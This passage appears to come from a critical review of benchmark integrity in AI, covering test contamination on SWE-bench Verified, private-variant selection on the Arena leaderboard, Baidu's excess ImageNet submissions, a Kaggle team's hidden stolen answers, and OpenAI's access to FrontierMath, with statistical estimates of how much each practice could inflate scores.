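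Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published scores, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had practised, the lead almost vanished, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, stayed ahead. They also let models practise on one half of a benchmark and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

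Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But several of the improved versions were themselves trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The original model catches up after similar training, which may show that the ability took little training to bring out, but doesn't show that the first gain was illusory. The result does undermine the claim that one published training method is much better than another.

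### A test for inflation that found none

If developers prepare for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for such a gap and found no statistically significant one. Their method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

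Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that had appeared in the announcements of at least one of eight large developers, including SWE-bench Verified, with ten that had not. All were published since 2024. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups, using a shared benchmark to keep the scales aligned. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equal to between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. They then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced a gap that large. The probability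 was between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on which benchmark the groups shared, with an average of 0.22.

This test can reliably detect only fairly large effects. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, a probability of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether gaps in both directions count. The observed gap would have to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant at the usual 5% level. To be detected four times out of five, the true inflation would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could easily miss inflation large enough to change their ranking.

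Ho and colleagues' analysis would miss some kinds of inflation, however large. If every developer prepared equally well for a benchmark, the formula would rate the benchmark as easier and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. Ho and colleagues also avoided collecting results from models heavily optimised for one benchmark, which makes sense for measuring general progress but excludes some of the models most likely to have inflated scores. And since they left out benchmarks from before 2024, their result doesn't conflict with what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K. The result is still evidence against the idea that the scores developers advertised in 2025 were mostly hollow, because a gap of a year's progress would have been hard to miss unless all the models shared it.

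### How many datasets a cheat would need

Many leaderboards combine dozens of datasets, and a developer who wanted to win by training on test questions would have to cover enough of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets that would take each model on a leaderboard to first place. It treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training on a dataset's test questions corresponds to bribing a voter. The calculation assumes that this training puts the model first on that dataset and leaves its scores on the others unchanged.

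The answer depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines results. Some average the scores. Others use the mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on a typical dataset. The figures below are medians over all the models:

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Models | Needed under average score | Needed under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 4,507 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU, by subject | 57 | 22 | 16 | 44.5 |

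An invented example shows why. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of 24 datasets and the leader averages 80%. Training on a dataset can add up to 40 points to the model's score there, so 13 perfect scores are enough to overtake the leader. Now suppose models are ranked by average win rate instead, and the model beats half its rivals on every dataset while the leader beats 99%. Training on a dataset can raise the model's win rate there to at most 100%, barely above the leader's, so the developer would need to train on all 24.

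Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because 24 datasets have only about 17 million combinations and a computer can try them all.

The medians make cheating look harder than it would be for a leading company, because they include thousands of mediocre models. If the model in the example averaged 79% instead of 60%, two datasets would be enough. The assumption that other scores stay the same is also doubtful, because practice on one set of multiple-choice questions helped models on several benchmarks. Averaging over many datasets mainly stops a weak model from reaching first place through a few leaked tests.

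### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

SWE-bench Verified has a single dataset of 500 tasks. The code, discussions and release notes behind them are public on the web, as are the fixes that human programmers wrote. OpenAI, which put the benchmark together in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

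One reason was contamination. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to test whether three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized the tasks. GPT-5 was given each task and its official fix, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. In some cases, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the old and new versions of the line that the fix had changed. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized.

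The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

These two faults make each other worse, because a programmer or model can know the required name only from having seen the official fix. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible to solve fairly, a model that had not memorized the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, the easiest way for a developer to gain points is to use a model that remembers the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a setting it recalled from a later version of the software. Those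 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the preceding six months. The model may have guessed some of the answers, so memory contributed at most 6.2 points on these tasks.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real improvements in programming. It has strong evidence that models had seen the tasks, but weaker evidence on how much this raised their scores. It states that exposed models were more likely to succeed but gives no figure, and Llemma's results on GSM1k show that exposure doesn't always help. The research organisation Epoch AI, which still runs the benchmark, labels it "Flawed".

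OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers put the share at 34.1%. For 9.4% of all tasks, they chose overly lenient tests as the main fault, which makes a task easier to pass. About 25% of all tasks had other faults, mostly tests or instructions that work against a correct solution. A model that failed all of these could score no more than about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them, and the score would be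 the same either way.

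## Private testing of many variants on the Arena leaderboard

Visitors to the Arena leaderboard write new questions every day, so a model can't do well there by memorising a fixed set of answers. But a company can test many unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the one that voters like best. These versions are called private variants because the public doesn't see their scores.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, which was called LMArena for a time. It calls each comparison between two unnamed models a battle, and visitors can declare a tie.

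### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams and online gamers. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them on a logarithmic scale, where a model's rating R is 400 · log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

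P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A model rated 50 points above another should win 57% of their battles if a tie counts as half a win, as it does in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *RSI Arena* (2026) gives 64% for a 100-point gap. A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, a difference no single visitor would notice, but it can move a model up several places on the leaderboard.

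The formula lets Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided both have been compared with common opponents. It also assumes that a single rating describes a model's strength against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts, perhaps because voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but the finding suggests that a company would learn more about which of its variants voters prefer from battles between them than from the ratings alone.

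### Finding 27 variants from Meta

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines who tested which models on Arena. Some of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The data covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, the companies and research groups that supply models.

Arena removed private variants from the records it shared, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025 they started 5,864 battles and asked each model who had made it. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questioning should not have affected the ratings.

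They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Reka, a small company, had one, and no academic laboratory had any. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. The period included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release, so Meta may have been testing more than usual.

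Private testing was common, however. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and over 400 public models. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the ratings of other companies' private variants, so their count shows that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not how much it gained by choosing the best one.

### How much the best variant gains

Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing variants with an average rating of 1200. The more variants the company tested, the higher its best rating was, because of the same winner's curse that inflates record scores. In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by choosing the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one.

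The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. Its summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. The highest of ten normally distributed ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above it. A 100-point gain from ten variants would therefore require a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 would require only about 27. Neither figure is a good guide to the gains of real companies without evidence of how widely their variants' ratings vary.

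The researchers also made real submissions, entering the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels in March 2025. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical models would typically end up about 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that always published the higher of two such ratings would gain about six points on average by luck.

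Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. But Singh and colleagues say these were the highest and lowest ratings they obtained, which makes the gap weaker evidence than the 3% suggests.

Similarity between models limits the gain from trying many of them on ImageNet, but it limits the gain less on Arena. Different visitors ask each Arena variant different questions, so chance affects the scores of even exact copies largely independently.

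### Who receives the votes and questions

Private testing also gives a company data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of Cohere's variants from one to three, the share of prompts (visitors' requests) they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%.

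Part of the difference came from how often Arena chose each model. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, but no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. A company that hosts its own model also sees every prompt the model receives. Providers that used another firm's hosting could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from their battles.

Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. In a sample of Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To measure how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to choose between its answers and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

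| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues infer that training on Arena data mostly helps on Arena. The claim that it helps there is well supported, at least for prompts like Arena's. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence that the gain is narrow, because practice at answering visitors' requests could make a model more useful in conversation without improving its general knowledge.

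Singh and colleagues also criticise how Arena retired models. They count 205 models that Arena had almost stopped using without notice, while its official list of retired models has only 47. Retiring models can affect the rankings because the questions change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model retired early is never tested on the new mixture. In a simulation with four models and changing questions, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking.

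### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different model. Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that Meta had optimised the experimental version for conversation.

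LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The model dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena applied style control, which statistically adjusts for features such as length and formatting. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was customised for human preference. It added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to tighten the rules.

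LMArena then added the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The fall may have been smaller than the rank suggests, because neighbouring models often had very close ratings. The released model also did respectably on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release. Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick because of the advertised rating got a different model from the one that received that rating.

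Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems at the services running the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* as he left the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

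*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites LeCun's remark and refers to an "admitted manipulation". That phrase fairly describes what he said, but he did not run the project. His account also does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can submit a different model to each benchmark without training any of them on test questions. Meta's own announcement is stronger evidence, because it attached the rating to an experimental version.

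### LMArena's reply to the study

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the study's main claims.

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, though some of those nine were part of the researchers' experiment. The reply is a good answer to the charge that private testing in general was secret, but a weaker one about testing many variants at once, because in it LMArena promised that a future policy would state this permission explicitly. A laboratory gains little from equal permission if it doesn't know it may enter 27 variants, though the number of variants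 tested for each provider can't show whether LMArena ever turned anyone away.

LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and it is right that the result gives no reason to think the ratings were faulty. But the researchers' argument doesn't depend on faulty ratings, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings is exploiting ordinary random error. Overlapping margins are also a poor test for the two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B. Their margins overlapped slightly, but the gap between their ratings was probably not due to chance alone.

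LMArena also correctly objects that the simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of spread. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation for variants of equal strength supports that estimate. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high, and ties would reduce that excess. With only 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 25 points.

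Voting continues after release, so any excess in the chosen variant's score that came from luck shrinks towards zero. How fast it shrinks depends on whether LMArena keeps counting the old votes. If it counts only votes cast after the variant was chosen, the excess disappears at once, leaving only ordinary error in either direction. If it adds 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000, an 11-point excess falls only to about 6.6 points. Reducing it to about one point takes 27,000 new votes.

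LMArena rejects the 112% gain from training on Arena data because it was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. The objection to the number is fair, because although the study reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and human rankings, a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that extra training would change both by the same amount. The experiment still makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's Arena score, and LMArena offers no measurement that contradicts this.

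The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena says open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributes to the study, and that the study's figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. If the 8.8% refers only to fully open-source models, adding the study's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

### Lucky variants and popular variants

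When a company picks the highest-rated of many variants, new votes will erase only part of that variant's lead. Suppose the company tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their long-run ratings among Arena's visitors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variant that rates highest in the test will on average be about 24 points above a typical one. Roughly seven of those points are luck and will fade as new people vote. The other 17 will remain because Arena's visitors do prefer that variant.

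The rating accurately measures what Arena's visitors like, but those 17 points may be inflation if a reader takes it as a measure of general ability, since voters can prefer a variant for its style or flattery. More votes can't show whether that happened, because they come from the same kind of visitor. Luck might have helped Meta's experimental Maverick reach second place, but the large effect of style control suggests that its manner of answering helped too.

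LMArena defended this sort of selection in a statement reported by The Decoder, saying that if private testing helps companies serve "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot and whose customers resemble Arena's visitors, but many customers don't resemble them. Singh and colleagues describe a user base that leans towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Singh and colleagues also describe a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, which excludes long documents.

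Because of the length limit, Arena could not have revealed that the released Maverick was bad at understanding long stories. On a test of this skill with texts of 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

Style control removes some of the advantage, but it can adjust only for features that somebody has thought to measure. *RSI Arena* reports that it has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, suggested looking instead at rankings from OpenRouter, a service through which people and companies switch between models for their own work (quoted by Willison). A model that merely makes a good first impression would find it harder to top those rankings, though they would depend on price and convenience as well as quality.

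### Arena's rules and conduct up to late 2026

Arena acted on some of the criticism. On 23 July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 18 September it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any publicly released model that it had first tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model has enough fresh votes. This covers more models than LMArena had promised in its reply, which mentioned only cases with more than ten variants in parallel. But the reply also promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, and the new rule doesn't specify a number.

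Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, addresses substitutions like Meta's. A company that wants a rating before general release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can no longer stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.

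Unreleased variants remain largely outside these restrictions:

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Results go privately to the company |
| Cap the number of private variants | Multiple variants allowed, with no fixed cap |
| Disclose how many variants a company tested | No such requirement |
| Set clear rules for retiring models | Public list of retired models, but Arena decides case by case |
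| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |

A company may also withdraw an unreleased variant before the test is complete. Readers therefore can't tell whether a new model's rating is its only result or the best of 50, so they can't estimate how much of it is due to luck. The "preliminary" tag means the rating may change, but it doesn't indicate by how much.

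The inequality in data probably continues too. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one, and Arena still shares conversations with the companies testing unreleased models. Arena also promises to release less data than it once did. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that from July 2025 it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. In the April 2026 version of its policy and the one in force in October, Arena mentions only "a fraction of the data", but still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard.

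The changelog does record routine safeguards and corrections. Arena filters out repeated prompts, questions that try to expose a model's identity, and visitors with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it found that voters in a new type of battle favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It corrected the ratings for both biases. In July it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, but the same method, applied on the day of release, would remove the part of a privately tested model's score that came from luck.

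Since September 2025, Arena has also sold the companies it ranks detailed evaluations based on its visitors' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The sales give Arena a reason to keep letting companies test many variants privately, since the companies that would lose most from a cap on variants are likely to be among its largest customers. None of this is evidence that Arena has altered a public rating for a customer.

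## Privileged access to test questions and answers

Arena lets every company test private variants, so a company that tests dozens of them breaks no rule. On other benchmarks, some contestants have learned more about the test than their rivals by exceeding a submission limit or copying hidden answers, and one company funded the benchmark itself. Such access doesn't prove anyone used it to raise a score.

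### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of the official test images secret. Teams uploaded their models' predictions to a server, which returned a score, and the upload page allowed no more than two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. More than 40 of the team's submissions came within five days in March.

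A Baidu team had built a supercomputer for training image models, and in *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) it reported a record error rate of 4.58% with five guesses allowed per image. Google had reached 4.82%, and Microsoft had reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 percentage points, or 240 of the 100,000 test images.

According to ImageNet's organizers, extra submissions could help a team in two ways. The team could submit many slight variations of one model and report the one that happened to score highest, or it could use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

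The first effect is easy to estimate. If a model's true error rate is 4.58%, its score on 100,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.066 points. When a team submits several equally good models and reports the best score, that score looks better than it should by the following amounts on average:

| Submissions | Models make independent mistakes | Every pair agrees on 98% of images |
|---|---|---|
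| 48, the limit | 0.15 points | 0.07 points |
| 200 | 0.18 points | 0.09 points |

Luck alone doesn't explain a lead of 0.24 points. Exceeding the limit added at most about 0.03 points of luck. These figures are probably too high, since the 200 submissions included early models with no chance of setting the record. Baidu's published error rate at the start of 2015 was 5.98%.

The second effect is harder to estimate. Feldman and colleagues' best attack, scaled down to 200 queries on 100,000 images, would gain about 0.4 points on the stricter measure that counts only the first guess. Nothing suggests that Baidu attempted such an attack, and ordinary tuning should gain less. But the blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* points to tight clusters of late submissions in ImageNet's graph, one of them ending in the record, and concludes that the team deliberately tuned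 its model on the test set.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence was more cautious in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015). He distinguished between checking test results too often to learn about a model and doing so to game the contest, and he asked for a formal analysis of the submissions. ImageNet's organizers said they could not interpret or review any team's results because they had to stay neutral.

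The ImageNet organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a "mistake", and the team withdrew *Deep Image*. Baidu then investigated, found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

Wu denied cheating in an email published in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). He read the limit as two submissions a week per person, which would have allowed the paper's five authors about 260 in half a year. He admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten a week. The burst of 40 submissions in March broke the rule even as he read it, and under his reading five people would have needed only five accounts. The evidence that the team broke the rule is strong, but nobody has shown how much of the 0.24 points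 came from doing so.

### Stolen answers in a Kaggle winner's code

The effect of cheating is much clearer in a Kaggle contest for the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my. Contestants used online listings to predict how quickly people would adopt the animals. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize.

Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, was helping the site use the winning entries. VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that he found answers to the test encoded in the winning team's program. The team had probably collected them from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my's own pages. It had hidden the code that decoded them among functions with dull names such as "process". Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th without the stolen answers.

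VICE reports that the winning program scored 0.912 out of 1 and that it inserted the true answer for only one pet in ten. These figures are inconsistent, because correcting one answer in ten removes about a tenth of the errors, which would raise a score of 0.43 only to about 0.49. The site's founder, Andy Koh, also said that the team had used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic", but 0.912 is hardly a realistic score. The rise from about 100th place to first is a better measure of what the cheating achieved.

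Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its highest-ranked contestants, whom it considered mainly responsible. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. Pleskov apologised on behalf of the team and said he would return the prize money. He blamed his wish to be first in Kaggle's overall ranking: "it was never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points".

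Organisers often leak answers by accident, too. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe several cases from over a decade of Kaggle contests:

- In a contest on detecting artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels. Contestants could predict the answers from the files' timestamps.
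- The same organisers had generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background. The resulting tiny difference in averages was enough to separate the two classes.
- In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a research paper had already described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it.

A contestant may exploit such a clue without knowing that it is a leak, because a program searching for anything that predicts the label will use a file's timestamp as readily as its contents. This affects the score much as stolen answers would, though perhaps no one is at fault.

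A fault in Kaggle's programming interface exposed private leaderboard results, according to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, though there is no evidence of cheating. One user asked how long this had gone on and whether anyone had exploited it. Kaggle denied that it was a data breach. A contestant who saw the private scores during a contest could have tuned a model to them, which would have defeated the purpose of dividing the test set.

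### A test set sorted by its answers in 2026

In June 2026, the contest site Zindi opened a challenge to identify fish ponds, for the United Nations agencies FAO and ITU, with 1,000 Swiss francs in prizes. The organisers had left the test examples sorted by label. The first 515 rows all belonged to one class and the rest to the other, so a contestant could get a perfect score from the row numbers alone.

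The contest began on 8 June. *High Alert* (2026), a contestant's notice asking the organisers for help, reports that about 19 people had perfect scores by 14 June. Another contestant had already explained the leak publicly. The scores are good evidence that people used the leak, but some may have done so only to prove it existed, since submitting a perfect score is the simplest way to do that. All 524 entrants had the same files, so those who spotted the leak first had an advantage only until the explanation appeared.

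### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. To avoid leaks, it had the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rivals scored around 2%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day.

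In January 2025, the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known who was paying for their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained what OpenAI had received for its funding. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

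Epoch AI said its contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's role without OpenAI's permission. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the forum post that this was a mistake and Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. The contract only partly excuses the nondisclosure, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it was free to tell the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it told only some of them.

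Besiroglu also said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to it, such an agreement covers only training, the inner loop. A company could still score many trial models on FrontierMath and keep the recipes that did best, which is the outer loop. Several people raised this in reply to Besiroglu. One pointed out that occasional scores for finished models would be much less useful to a developer than being able to run the test on demand.

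An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders had no way to check this. Besiroglu had described the held-back set as a means of independent verification, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in January that Epoch AI was still developing the set. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI's score was genuine.

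When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored lower than OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given its model more computation or better supporting software. It had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Training on the problems would not by itself explain the gap, because a model that had memorised the answers should also reproduce them when Epoch AI tests it.

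### Scores on shared and held-back problems

If OpenAI's models had benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it holds than on comparable ones that Epoch AI keeps back. Epoch AI has published this comparison for later models. FrontierMath's ordinary problems form Tiers 1 to 3, and an extra set of harder ones forms Tier 4. The first row below comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the others from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

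| Model | Problems | Solved, solutions shared with OpenAI | Solved, solutions held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-back problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 Pro's results show no evidence of overfitting, and that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant.

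The Tier 4 results don't rule out an advantage on the shared problems, because the held-back problems are probably easier. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the shared problems, with a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

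Testing another company's model on the same two groups of problems would help explain the difference. If that model also did ten points better on the shared problems of Tiers 1 to 3, those problems would simply be easier. If only OpenAI's models did, OpenAI's access would be a likely cause. Detecting a small effect this way would require many more held-back problems.

The results also can't show whether OpenAI's access affected o3's score, because they come from later models. And they use an old version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

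Branford and Kraft accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove, but their claim that the deal between the two organisations "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is too strong. OpenAI's access gave readers good reason to discount a score that only OpenAI had measured, and the secrecy kept them from knowing this. But there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

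### What different safeguards block

A safeguard that would have stopped Baidu would have done nothing about PetFinder:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limit | Developing a model by checking hundreds of test scores | Extra accounts and leaked answers |
| Hidden final test set | Tuning to the scores shown during a contest | Answers that contestants can find elsewhere |
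| Semi-private test set | Training on published questions | Companies keeping the questions sent to their models |
| Inspection of the winner's code | Stored answers and other tricks in the program | Models whose developers keep the code and weights secret |
| Disclosure of funding and access | Readers mistaking a sponsor's test for an independent one | Any actual misuse of the access |

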